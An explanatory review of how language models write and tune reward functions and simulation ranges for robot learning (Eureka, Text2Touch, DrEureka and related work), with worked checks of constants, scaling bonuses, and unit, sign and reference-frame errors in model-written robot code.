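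A reward with a wrong shape can still train a good policy. Another function for the hand gives a reward of 0.41 to a fingertip 9 cm from the object and the maximum of 1 to one 11 cm away, because the code sets the distance to zero for any finger beyond 10 cm. A separate penalty of 0.5 for having any finger that far away only partly offsets the mistake. Yet the trained policy scored 1.45 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1. One possible reason is that the software added a fixed bonus for each success to GPT-4's reward.

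### Letting the model scale the success bonus

A fixed bonus brings back the problem of scale. If the model writes a reward $R_{LLM}$ and the software adds a bonus $B$ whenever the robot succeeds, the total is

$$R_{total} = R_{LLM} + B.$$

Suppose the success bonus $B$ is 10 and the model's terms add up to about 0.5 per step, so a success is worth about 20 ordinary steps. If the model makes every weight 100 times larger and $B$ stays at 10, a success is worth only a fifth of a step, and the reward gives the robot little incentive to finish the task. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the best motion unchanged only if the bonus is multiplied by that number too.

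Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Text2Touch*, on a much harder task than most of Eureka's. A four-fingered hand with touch sensors had to hold an object off its palm and rotate it about any of three axes, with the palm facing up or down. Each time the object reached a small target rotation, the simulator counted a success and set a new target. Field and colleagues found that the size of $R_{LLM}$ varied widely between generated functions, so no single $B$ suited them all.

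Field and colleagues solved this by passing the bonus, and a penalty for ending the attempt early, to the reward function as variables. Using comments in the prompt, they told the model to scale the bonus and add it, and to scale the penalty and subtract it. The prompt did not include the conditions for success or failure. They also gave the model a complete list of the simulator's variables and their types, because the task had over 70 variables and the models often used them incorrectly.

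Field and colleagues tried both changes, separately and together, on five models. For each combination of model and prompt, they generated 100 reward functions over repeated searches with short training runs. They then retrained with the best function from each combination five times, for 8 billion simulation steps each time. The table gives the solve rates.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
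|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Variable list only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scalable bonus and penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Both | 84% | 28% | 31% | 10% | 16% |

Without the scalable variables, no policy completed a fifth of a turn per attempt. With both changes, the best policy from each model completed between 5.1 and 5.5 turns, compared with 4.9 for a carefully tuned human-written reward. Every model needed the scalable bonus, but the bonus alone was enough only for Llama and DeepSeek. The other three models presumably failed with the bonus alone because they could not write working code for so many variables.

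The comparison does not prove that scale caused the difference. The two variables also showed the model that success and failure signals existed and gave it something to build on, which the original prompt did not. Field and colleagues introduced the bonus and the penalty together, and they report no test of several fixed bonus sizes chosen by a person. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, given the zeros across all five models.

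In one printed reward function, DeepSeek-R1 multiplies the bonus by 35 when the object is within 5 cm of its target position and close to the target orientation, and multiplies the penalty by 0.01. In the training log, the bonus averages 2.0 per step, more than any other term. The penalty rounds to zero, so it has almost no effect.

The same function has two faulty shapes of its own. When the object is outside the success zone, the code multiplies the bonus by

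$$10\left(1 - \frac{p}{0.05}\right)\left(1 - \frac{q}{0.2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the position error in metres and $q$ is the orientation error. The intention was evidently to pay less as the errors grow. But if both errors are too large, both brackets are negative and their product is positive. At $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.6$, the multiplier is 40, more than the 35 for a good result. This probably did little harm, because the simulator's own conditions for success should keep the bonus at zero when the object is so far off.

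The other fault is a term labelled as a velocity penalty. The code adds half of $\exp(-(0.1v + 0.05\omega))$ to the reward, where $v$ is the object's speed and $\omega$ its angular speed. This favours slow movement, but the coefficients are so small that the object would have to spin more than twice a second to halve the term. The term stayed at about 0.49 throughout training, so it acted as a constant bonus for keeping the attempt going. It also appears in the log with a minus sign, although the code adds it.

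Even so, on a real robot hand, policies trained with model-written rewards turned objects further than those trained with the human-written one. Across ten household objects and six combinations of axis and palm direction, the human-written reward led to an average of 0.99 turns in attempts of up to 30 seconds, compared with 1.18 for GPT-4o's, 1.28 for Gemini's and 1.37 for DeepSeek's. The winning model-written functions used between 5 and 12 of the simulator's variables, while the human-written one used 66, so a person could check all the constants in a model-written function much faster.

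### What prompts now advise

Ma and colleagues told the model in their prompt that it could bring the reward or its terms into a fixed range with a function such as an exponential, but that it then had to give each transformed term its own temperature as a named variable. The prompts of Field and colleagues and of *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) use nearly the same wording. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps this advice but warns that bounding rewards is optional, since a wrong bound can keep the learning algorithm from finding the best policy. It also suggests a bonus for reaching the goal.

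Bounding a reward can work badly in a task such as running as fast as possible. If the model scores speed as $\tanh(v)$, with $v$ in metres per second, a robot running at 3 m/s earns 0.995, and running at 5 m/s adds only 0.005. With normalisation, the model therefore has to choose a temperature for a bounded quantity instead of a weight for a large, unbounded one.

*Debate2Create* (2026) applies the advice in a newer system that redesigns a simulated robot's body and reward function together. One GPT-5.2 agent proposes changes to the body, such as longer legs, and another criticises them and writes the reward. The reward prompt tells the model to normalise and bound the terms with functions such as tanh or a scaled exponential, clip extreme values, and name a temperature for each component. Bounded terms recur in the resulting functions, and the paper says they reduce reward hacking, in which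 a robot collects reward without doing the intended task.

On the robots' original bodies, rewards from this system improved the distance-based score on four of five movement tasks, by between 4% and 29%, and lowered it by 2% on the fifth. These results reflect the whole system, including GPT-5.2, the debate and the search over many candidates, so the advice's contribution can't be isolated from them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rewards written with and without the advice.

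One of Eureka's best rewards, for opening a cabinet, includes the term $\exp(20x)$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. At 0.39, the opening that counts as success, this term is worth about 2,400, while the other two terms never exceed 1. The policy trained with this reward scored 11.98 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1. The large term may have helped, because once the robot's hand was on the handle, pulling raised the reward far more than anything else it could do.

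Models can also follow the naming rule without gaining anything from it. In one printed reward for the robot hand, GPT-4 wrote `exp(-20 * rot_diff)` and then defined `rotation_temp = 20.0` on a later line but never used it. Changing `rotation_temp` to 10 would not change the reward, so any difference in the trained policy would be due to chance. A program can catch this by looking for variables that the code defines but never uses.

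The tips also don't include a way to choose the temperature. The rule $T = 1/d$ needs a typical distance, which the prompt could supply for each variable, for example from a few random movements in the simulator. For `rot_diff`, a reader can work out the distance from the formula $(1 - \cos(\theta/2))/2$, where $\theta$ is the orientation error (up to 180 degrees). At an error of about 52 degrees, a temperature of 20 gives the strongest signal. At 90 degrees the best temperature would be about 7, which a model can't infer from the number 20 alone.

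## Correcting reward constants and simulation ranges from training results

A model can't determine from the code alone whether a temperature should be 7 or 20. But a training run records each reward term's value as the robot learns, and the model can use these values to correct the constants. Ma and colleagues built Eureka around this kind of correction.

### Eureka's search, step by step

Eureka compares reward functions using a fitness function, a separate measure of task success that stays the same when the reward changes. The reward itself can't be used for this, because doubling every weight would double the score without improving the robot. For a simulated humanoid that has to run, the fitness function is its forward speed. For opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. The search then repeats five steps.

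1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt.
2. The learning algorithm trains one policy on each function that runs without an error.
3. The fitness function scores the policies.
4. The software keeps the reward function behind the best policy and summarises its training run in text. The summary gives the value of every reward component, the fitness and the length of the attempts at ten points during training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum of each.
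5. GPT-4 reads that function and its summary, and writes 16 new versions.

One search lasts five rounds and trains up to 80 policies. GPT-4 receives only the last selected function and its summary, with no record of earlier changes that failed.

The prompt also explains how to read the summary. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 "must re-scale its value to a proper range", which the prompt does not define.

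A constant that looks fine in the code can turn out to be bad when checked against the summary. In one experiment, GPT-4 started from a human-written reward for two robot hands that pour from a kettle into a bucket. One term rewards bringing the spout to the bucket, but only while the distances from each hand's five fingertips to the handle it should hold add up to no more than 0.7. In the summary, the left hand's total was 0.69 in one snapshot and between 0.81 and 1.47 in the other nine, so the term was seldom active and averaged 0.03 out of a possible 0.5. The success rate was 11% with the human-written reward and 91% with GPT-4's best revision after one round.

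A reward component can still be working when its value stays flat, though. When a robot hand learned to turn an object to a series of target orientations, the rotation term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first snapshot, which the prompt describes as a sign that the robot is not learning from it. Meanwhile, the number of targets reached in a row rose from 0.8 to almost 9, and GPT-4 left the term unchanged. The term's average barely moved because the simulator sets a new target after each success, so a better policy starts on the next large error sooner.

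### One correction in detail

For the running humanoid, GPT-4 first dropped a term that had been exactly zero throughout training. It then wrote a reward with two terms,

$$R = e^{v/T_v} + e^{h/T_h},$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ the height of the torso, and both temperatures were 1. During training, the speed term climbed from 1 to more than 200, while the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect. To balance the two, it raised $T_v$ to 5 and $T_h$ to 10. Because the temperature divides here, a higher value makes a term smaller and flatter. The table shows the effect for a robot running at 4 m/s with its torso at 1.19 m.

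| | $T_v = 1$, $T_h = 1$ | $T_v = 5$, $T_h = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 55 | 2.2 |
| Posture term | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gain from running 0.1 m/s faster | 5.7 | 0.045 |
| Gain from holding the torso 10 cm higher | 0.35 | 0.011 |

The edit fixed the difference in scale, making the speed term twice the posture term instead of 17 times. But the posture term still hardly changes, which is the problem GPT-4 was trying to solve. Over the heights in the training record, the new term varies only between 1.12 and 1.13. A lower $T_h$ would have made it steeper, but also larger.

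GPT-4 also added a penalty on large actions, $-e^{|a|/5}$, which subtracts 1 from the reward at each step even when the action is zero. The fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. As with the spin penalty for the robot hand, the rise could be due to chance, and even if it isn't, the scores can't show which of the three changes helped.

In another printed edit, GPT-4 raised a rotation temperature for the robot hand from 20 to 30. By the rule $T = 1/d$, a temperature of 20 suits an orientation error of about 52 degrees, and a temperature of 30 suits an error of about 42 degrees. Ma and colleagues give no scores for this edit.

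### Results and costs

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They report that its rewards outperformed expert human ones on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The average improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped at three times the human level.

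The learning settings suited the human rewards, which put GPT-4's at a disadvantage in the comparison. But Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 an advantage by running five searches per task and reporting the best, so each winning reward came from up to 400 candidates.

Two further tests suggest that the feedback mattered. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the component values, the average score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on tasks with more joints and sensor readings. When GPT-4 wrote 32 functions at once with no feedback, the best one performed worse than the best one from two rounds of 16.

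A search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, which ran thousands of copies of a simulated robot in parallel. The method requires a fast simulator and a usable fitness function.

### Tuning the numbers by ranking attempts

Eureka uses the same tool, rewriting code, whether the fault is a missing term or a weight that is too low. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, let GPT-4 choose the terms and left most of the numbers to a statistical procedure. They cite a case from Yu and colleagues' system, in which a model set a torso height of 0.3 m for a moonwalk and, when asked why, called the value "arbitrary". (It was also the default height in that system's prompt, which is probably the better explanation.)

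GPT-4 first breaks the task into steps, lists what the robot should and should not do in each, and writes a reward function. The prompt requires every number to be an argument with a default value, such as `pull_weight=1.0`, so that software can change it without editing the code.

Training then alternates with correction. After every 10,000 steps or 100 rounds of training, depending on the simulator, the software collects a handful of attempts and describes each one by the final values of its reward features, such as the distance to the handle. GPT-4 ranks the attempts from best to worse, and the current reward function ranks them too. Where the rankings disagree, the software looks for argument values that would bring the reward closer to GPT-4's order. It assumes that GPT-4 prefers attempt $B$ to attempt $A$ with probability

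$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\beta R(B)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an attempt and $\beta$, here 0.9, sets how reliable the rankings are supposed to be. Because the formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, a few wrong rankings do not ruin the result.

Suppose the reward for opening a drawer subtracts the hand's distance from the handle and the drawer's distance from fully open, each in meters with a weight of 1. In attempt $A$, the hand rests 2 cm from the handle and the drawer still has 40 cm to go. In attempt $B$, the robot pulls the drawer 10 cm before its hand slips 25 cm away. Counting only the final step, the reward is −0.42 for $A$ and −0.55 for $B$, so $A$ scores higher. GPT-4 would probably rank $B$ higher, because pulling is a later stage than reaching. A logistic formula converts the difference in reward into the probability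 that $B$ is preferred. That probability is 0.47 with the present weights, 0.57 if the pulling weight is 5, and 0.68 if it is 10, so the software raises the pulling weight. Zeng and colleagues saw a policy that had settled on holding the handle begin to pull as this weight increased.

If the rankings agree but the robot still fails, the software asks GPT-4 which argument to change and uses only the direction of the suggested change. If GPT-4 suggests raising a weight, for example, the software ignores the suggested number and searches for a higher value that preserves the agreed rankings.

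The procedure can only tune numbers that GPT-4 has made function arguments. The printed reward for opening a drawer still has thresholds of 2 cm and 15 cm in its body. The prompt includes an instruction against this, but also, presumably by mistake, an instruction to include such numbers. The same function has an "alignment" term and an "approach" term that both penalise the distance to the handle, so no ranking could show how to divide the weight between them.

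With the original numbers, GPT-4's rewards almost never led to success at picking up a cube or inserting a peg. After tuning, the policies did about as well as those trained on expert rewards in five of six simulated tasks. In the sixth, pushing a chair to a target, the original numbers gave 69% success. Rankings alone raised this to 74%, GPT-4's suggested directions alone to 76%, and both together to 84%. The expert reward never got above 35%. Results for the chair varied by 10 to 16 percentage points between training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

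Zeng and colleagues also ran Eureka on three tasks. The table gives the highest success rate during training and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that GPT-4 read and wrote.

| Task | Eureka, success | Self-alignment, success | Eureka, tokens | Self-alignment, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet | 100% | 100% | 64,698 | 15,633 |
| Push a door open | 0% | 100% | 1,284,924 | 17,543 |
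| Open scissors | 0.24% | 94.54% | 1,338,778 | 130,969 |

The results for the door and scissors are weak evidence of how Eureka performs as Ma and colleagues ran it. In this rerun, each policy trained for only 5 epochs (rounds of training) before GPT-4 received feedback, although Zeng and colleagues note that visible progress often takes hundreds or thousands. Ma and colleagues' printed example for the kettle, another task in the same two-handed family, has snapshots 300 epochs apart. The token saving is more believable because a ranking is much shorter than 16 programs.

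GPT-4 also made ranking errors. Among five attempts that had not yet opened a drawer, it ranked one with the hand 1.7 cm from the drawer fourth, behind one with the hand 5.9 cm away. Given the task "open the cabinet drawer", it treated any open drawer as a success and ranked attempts by how well the hand lined up with the handle. Tuning on those rankings would have fitted the weights to the wrong goal. Adding "as much as possible" to the task fixed this. The rankings also use only the last moment of each attempt, so they don't work for tasks such as walking in an S shape.

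### Changing the weights during training

The software kept changing the weights for picking up a cube during training. It first raised the weight on approaching the cube, then the weight on grasping it, and later the weight on carrying it to the goal. Zeng and colleagues note that a policy trained from the start on the final weights may not do as well. The best weights can therefore depend on the stage of learning.

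*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) aims to adjust the weights of reward terms during training. It keeps the human-written terms and estimates separately, for each term $k$, how much better an action is than usual, $A_k$. The policy learns from the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k A_k$. Before training, GPT-4o writes several formulas for computing the weights from recent results. Every 100 epochs, it receives the recent reward from each term and chooses one formula. The software computes the weights and adds 0.5 to each, so that a term with a computed weight of zero still counts.

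One formula computes each term's weight from its share of the total reward. If two terms earn 30 and 10, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and their weights become 1.25 and 0.75. A penalty can make a weight negative. If the second term instead earns −15, the total is 15, the shares are 2 and −1, and the weights become 2.5 and −0.5. Unless the software guards against this, the negative weight would reward the robot for doing what the penalty is meant to discourage.

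Across six simulated tasks, training with the schedule produced an average of 6.48% more reward than ordinary training. Part of that gain came from an extra reward term that GPT-4o wrote, and without it the average gain was about 4.3%. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing the formulas at random and letting GPT-4o write the weights directly. The table shows the change in reward compared with ordinary training.

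| Task | GPT-4o chooses a formula | Random formula | GPT-4o writes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | +6.2% | +1.6% | +3.4% |
| Four-legged "ant" | +6.5% | −2.1% | −2.3% |
| Shadow Hand | +9.2% | −2.6% | +1.4% |
| Quadcopter | +6.0% | +2.6% | −3.7% |
| Allegro Hand | +3.2% | −10.7% | −14.5% |
| Two-legged robot | +7.7% | +1.9% | +4.5% |

Weights that GPT-4o wrote directly did no better on average than a randomly chosen formula. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but the pattern fits the one in self-alignment, where the model's judgement was more useful for choosing a direction or a rule than for choosing the number. All the results come from simulation and measure reward collected, not tasks completed.

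Rescheduling keeps the reward terms a designer chose, so apart from the single extra term, it can't add a missing one. Eureka and *Debate2Create* can add missing terms because they search over the terms themselves.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied failed reward functions and repairs based on diagnosing the failure. Success depended sharply on an added exploration coefficient, a number that sets how strongly the learner favours trying unfamiliar things. The experiments used grid worlds, puzzles in which a character moves between squares, rather than robots, but they show that a repair can introduce a new constant that someone then has to tune.

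### Finding where a policy stops working

A simulator also contains constants, such as floor friction and motor strength, and a policy that depends on one exact value may fail on a real robot. A common remedy is domain randomization, which varies these quantities during training so that the policy learns to handle different values. Someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy isn't ready for the real floor, and if they are too wide, the robot may learn to move badly or not at all.

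*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measures which simulation values are reasonable before GPT-4 chooses the ranges. First, a Eureka search with safety instructions in the prompt produces a reward function and a policy trained without randomization. The software then tests that policy in simulation, changing one physical quantity at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still performs well enough become the limits for that quantity. Finally, GPT-4 reads the limits, decides which quantities to vary, and picks a range for each.

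The table shows some of these quantities for a four-legged robot that has to run at 2 m/s. The last column comes from one of GPT-4's 16 proposals.

| Quantity | Values tried | Limits where the policy still worked | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
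| Motor strength (multiple of normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Sudden push | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

For several of these settings, the test does most of the narrowing. Nothing in the name of the joint friction setting shows that 0.01 is a high value, and the test cut its range by a factor of 1,000. If the shift in the centre of mass is in metres, as seems likely, the original range would have put the centre of mass 10 m away from the robot. For friction, the test ruled out nothing, and GPT-4 narrowed the range using general knowledge about tiles, grass and dirt.

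Testing one quantity at a time needs no further training, but it misses combinations. A robot that can cope with half-strength motors or 5 kg of extra weight may not cope with both together. GPT-4 tends to choose well inside the limits, which leaves some margin for such combinations, but the method doesn't check whether that margin is enough.

When the prompt includes a measurement, GPT-4 can choose a much tighter range. In a test with a robot hand that rotates a cube, the allowed cube mass was 0.01 to 1 kg, but a comment in the prompt gave the real cube's mass as 0.046 kg. GPT-4 chose 0.04 to 0.05 kg.

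### Results on real robots

Ma and colleagues trained a policy on each of the 16 proposals and ran all 16 policies on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, along a 5 m track. They could not choose the best one in simulation because each policy had trained on a different set of conditions. The table shows the average speed and distance. All rows except the last use the same GPT-4 reward function.

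| Ranges in simulation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, with no limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, with only the values tried | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| The full limits | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 within the limits, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4 within the limits, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
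| Human-written reward and human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |

Without the measured limits, GPT-4's ranges were far worse than no randomization. Of the 16 policies, 15 moved too violently to be safe, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection, so Ma and colleagues counted all 15 as zero. The average speed of 0.09 m/s over 16 policies implies that the remaining one ran at about 1.4 m/s. The failure suggests that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the published human ranges for this robot.

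It is less certain how much GPT-4 helped by choosing ranges within the limits. Its ranges gave an average speed of 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.43 m/s for the full limits, but speeds with the full limits varied by 0.45 m/s between trials. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to friction, because the full range of 0 to 10 pushed the robot to use excessive force, as shown by higher hip torques.

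The DrEureka paper also compares GPT-4 with two standard optimisation methods that improve the ranges by repeatedly testing policies on the real robot. Starting from the same limits, these methods reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s and took 10 and 20 hours, while DrEureka took 3 hours.

In the cube task, the policy trained on the human-written reward and ranges turned the cube by 3.24 radians in 20 seconds, or about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, about one and a half turns. The best result is 2.9 times the human design's, or 190% more, although the paper's introduction describes it as nearly 300% more rotations. DrEureka's policies were also more likely to drop the cube. They held it for 16.3 seconds on average, compared with the full 20 for the human design.

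The last task, balancing the Go1 robot on a yoga ball, had no published reward or simulation ranges. The simulator could only model the ball as a rigid sphere. After reading in the prompt that the real ball was hollow and bouncy, GPT-4 chose wide ranges for its bounciness and friction. In the laboratory, where a loose strap held the robot near a central point, it stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

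The reward function behind that result has two temperatures that GPT-4 labelled "fine-tuned", and neither has much effect. The height term is $e^{(z - z_0)/7}$ when the robot's height $z$ is above the threshold $z_0$, and zero otherwise. At 5 cm above the threshold it equals 1.007, so it is in effect a fixed bonus for staying up. The balance term uses $e^{-d/5}$, where $d$ is a foot's distance from the top of the ball. Moving the feet from 40 cm to 20 cm away adds about 0.08 to the reward, while $1 - d$, the simpler formula in another printed attempt, would have added 0.2. The policy learned to balance anyway, so a good result on the robot does not show that every constant was well chosen.

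### What the score leaves out

Training results can show that a reward term is too large, too small or never active, but they can't show harm that nobody measures. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that searching for the highest score tends to favour reward functions without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque.

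Their test on the Go1 supports this. A policy trained with a reward function from plain Eureka, without safety instructions, could not walk on the real robot. A policy trained with a reward function from a search with safety instructions reached 1.21 m/s. Neither policy was trained with randomization. Each reward function came from a single search, so chance may have affected the results.

The prompt includes safety instructions for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay away from their limits, but the fitness function doesn't measure any of these. It adds up $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the attempt, where $v$ is the forward speed, so a smooth run and a violent one at 2 m/s score the same. If GPT-4 had ignored the instructions in some of its 16 reward functions, the search would not have rejected those functions on that basis.

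GPT-4 did follow them, and it chose a form that makes the safety terms hard to outweigh. The final function multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5q}\; e^{-0.1\,\Delta a}\; L,$$

where $h$ is the torso's height, $q$ measures its tilt, $\Delta a$ is the change in the commands since the last step, and $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. A product has no weights to balance, since making one factor ten times larger makes the whole reward ten times larger. A robot running at exactly 2 m/s earns nothing in a step where a joint passes its limit. The temperatures still matter, and the one for smoothness is gentle. All 12 joint commands would have to jump by 2 units in a single step to halve the reward.

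Some safety terms also need a scale that GPT-4 can't work out. In the yoga ball task, the simulator's torque values come from a model whose workings GPT-4 can't see, so Ma and colleagues wrote in the prompt that any weight on torque should be near 0.00001. GPT-4 left torque out of the final reward function and penalised large and abrupt commands instead.

A person can also judge qualities the fitness function doesn't measure. In an experiment from the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with plain-language comments from someone watching the humanoid run, and GPT-4 revised one reward function per round. They then showed 20 people videos of this robot and of one trained with the best automatically generated reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments. It had a steadier gait but ran a little slower, so it scored lower on the fitness function,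 which measures only speed.

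## Units, signs and reference frames

A constant can be the right number for the task and still produce the wrong motion. If a model decides that a robot should tilt its torso by 90 degrees and writes `set_pitch(90)`, the call doesn't state the unit, and the code inside the function determines whether 90 means degrees or radians. Similarly, `x = 0.5` doesn't show whether positive x means forward or east, or where the half metre is measured from.

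### Ninety radians

A full turn is $2\pi$, or about 6.28, radians. If `set_pitch` expects radians, a value of 90 is 14 full turns plus 117 degrees, which gives the same orientation as 117 degrees. A robot meant to stand upright at 90 degrees then leans 27 degrees backwards, and someone watching might mistake the unit error for a balance problem.

Unlike an angle, a turning speed doesn't wrap around. A target of 90 degrees per second is 15 revolutions per minute, but 90 radians per second is about 859. No four-legged robot can turn at 859 revolutions per minute, but the target still distorts the motion. With the weights Yu and colleagues chose for Language to Rewards, turning 0.1 radians per second faster would cut the cost by about 1.8. Tipping the torso over by 90 degrees would add only 1.5, so the optimiser would sacrifice posture to turn faster.

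Unit errors are harder to catch when the angle is small. If a program passes 5 degrees as 5 radians, the angle becomes 286 degrees, which points the nose 74 degrees down. A range check would accept this value because 5 lies between 0 and $2\pi$. If a program instead passes 1.57 radians to a function that expects degrees, the torso tilts by about a degree and a half, and the robot seems to have ignored the instruction.

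### Lengths and fractions

Research code mostly uses metres, while RAPID, the programming language of ABB's industrial robots, uses millimetres. A height of 100 sent to an interface in metres puts the target 100 m up, and a motion planner will refuse it. A height of 0.1 sent to an interface in millimetres is only a tenth of a millimetre, and the program carries on as if nothing were wrong. Units built from lengths have the same problem. A stiffness of 300 N/m equals 0.3 N/mm, so if the interface expects N/mm, 300 makes the arm a thousand times too stiff. A target 1 cm below the table top then calls for 3,000 N instead of 3 N. (Millimetres can also reduce an exponential reward term to zero, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 10 per metre.)

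Some interfaces use a fraction of the available range instead of a physical unit. In Yu and colleagues' system, 0 means a closed drawer and 1 a fully open one. If the drawer slides out 40 cm and the user asks for 20 cm, the right value is 0.5. A value of 0.2, the distance in metres, would open it only 8 cm. Eureka's cabinet task counted an opening of 0.39, probably in metres, as success, but the same number in Yu and colleagues' system would leave the drawer less than half open. CodeActionBench also sets the gripper's opening on a scale from 0 to 1, so a program that passes 0.10 to mean 0.10 m would open it by only a tenth of its range.

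Fractions of a cycle can wrap around too. Yu and colleagues' prompt defines the timing difference between two legs as a fraction of the stepping cycle, so 0.5 makes them move in opposition. If GPT-4 wrote 180, thinking of degrees, the difference would be 180 whole cycles and the legs would move together.

### What the Language to Rewards prompts leave to the model

The unit changes from degrees to radians between the two GPT-4 calls in this system. The example program in the second prompt converts angles with expressions such as `np.deg2rad(15)`. GPT-4 can copy each angle from the form and let that function do the arithmetic, but it has to include the conversion every time, including for the turning speed. In one program for turning on a tap, GPT-4 used two conventions for the same handle, setting its orientation with `np.deg2rad(90)` and the opening of the tap with a fraction of 1.

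The order of the angles also changes, from roll then pitch in the form to pitch then roll in the function. If GPT-4 copied them in the form's order, a robot told to stand upright would roll onto its side. Both angles would be in the correct unit, so a unit check could not find the mistake. Naming the argument, as in `target_torso_pitch=`, would prevent it, but the example passes the values by position.

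The prompt also leaves some directions undefined. It gives the heading as 0 for east and $\pi$ for west, followed by "etc." North is $0.5\pi$ if angles grow anticlockwise, as in mathematics, and $1.5\pi$ if they grow clockwise, as on a compass. The prompt doesn't specify which way a positive turning speed turns the robot. Yu and colleagues' tests could hardly have exposed a mistake in these directions. The two heading tasks were to face the sunrise and the sunset, and east and west have the same values under both conventions. For spinning, the expected behaviour was only a fast turning speed.

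The baseline prompt, in which GPT-4 calls control primitives, does define these directions, but they conflict. Headings increase anticlockwise, from 0 (east) to $0.5\pi$ (north), while a positive turning speed turns the robot right, which is clockwise. A robot facing east therefore needs a negative turning speed to increase its heading to north. If a program with access to a heading sensor set the turning speed in proportion to the remaining angle, as the cup program does with distance, a positive gain would turn the robot right, away from north, and it would settle facing south.

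In the same prompt, a positive joint angle swings a leg outward, which is to the right for the right legs and to the left for the left legs. To swing all four legs to the same side, GPT-4 has to write opposite signs for the right and left legs.

### Robot coordinates and world coordinates

A reference frame is the origin and the set of axes from which a program measures positions. Suppose a robot stands at the point (2, 3) in a room, with x pointing east and y pointing north, and faces north. It sees a cup 0.5 m straight ahead, so in the robot's own frame, where x points forward and y to the left, the cup is at (0.5, 0). To convert a point $(x, y)$ to room coordinates, the program rotates it by the robot's heading $\theta$ and adds the robot's position $(x_0, y_0)$:

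$$x_w = x_0 + x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y_w = y_0 + x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

The cup is therefore at (2, 3.5). A program that skips the conversion sends the robot to (0.5, 0), more than 3 m from the cup. A program that applies the conversion backwards, from room to robot, sends it to (−3, 1.5). If the robot starts at the origin facing east, the correct program and both faulty ones give (0.5, 0), so a test from that position would not catch either error.

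Three-dimensional orientations can cause similar errors. Programs often store them as quaternions, which are sets of four numbers, and some libraries put the scalar part first while others put it last. The quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation if the scalar comes first but half a turn about the x axis if it comes last, which can leave a gripper pointing up instead of down.

Drones often use a frame whose axes point north, east and down, while much robot software uses east, north and up. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), which describes a drone that follows spoken-style instructions, notes that its commands must be explicitly converted between the two frames. Without the conversion, a command to climb 20 m would make the drone descend 20 m, and a command to fly north would send it east.

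### How often models make these mistakes

Nobody seems to have published a rate of unit errors in model-written robot code. Chen and Huang's study of laboratory programs counted invented dimensions, but not wrong units. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a model edited RAPID programs. With English prompts, the model changed arguments correctly in 99.63% of cases and added an offset correctly in 91.97%. The mistakes the paper describes are unnecessary instructions and changes to arguments that should have stayed the same, often the velocity. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists typical errors in RAPID code that a model wrote without access to manuals, including invented instructions and invalid signal declarations. The list doesn't include unit errors, but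 it comes from only five programs.

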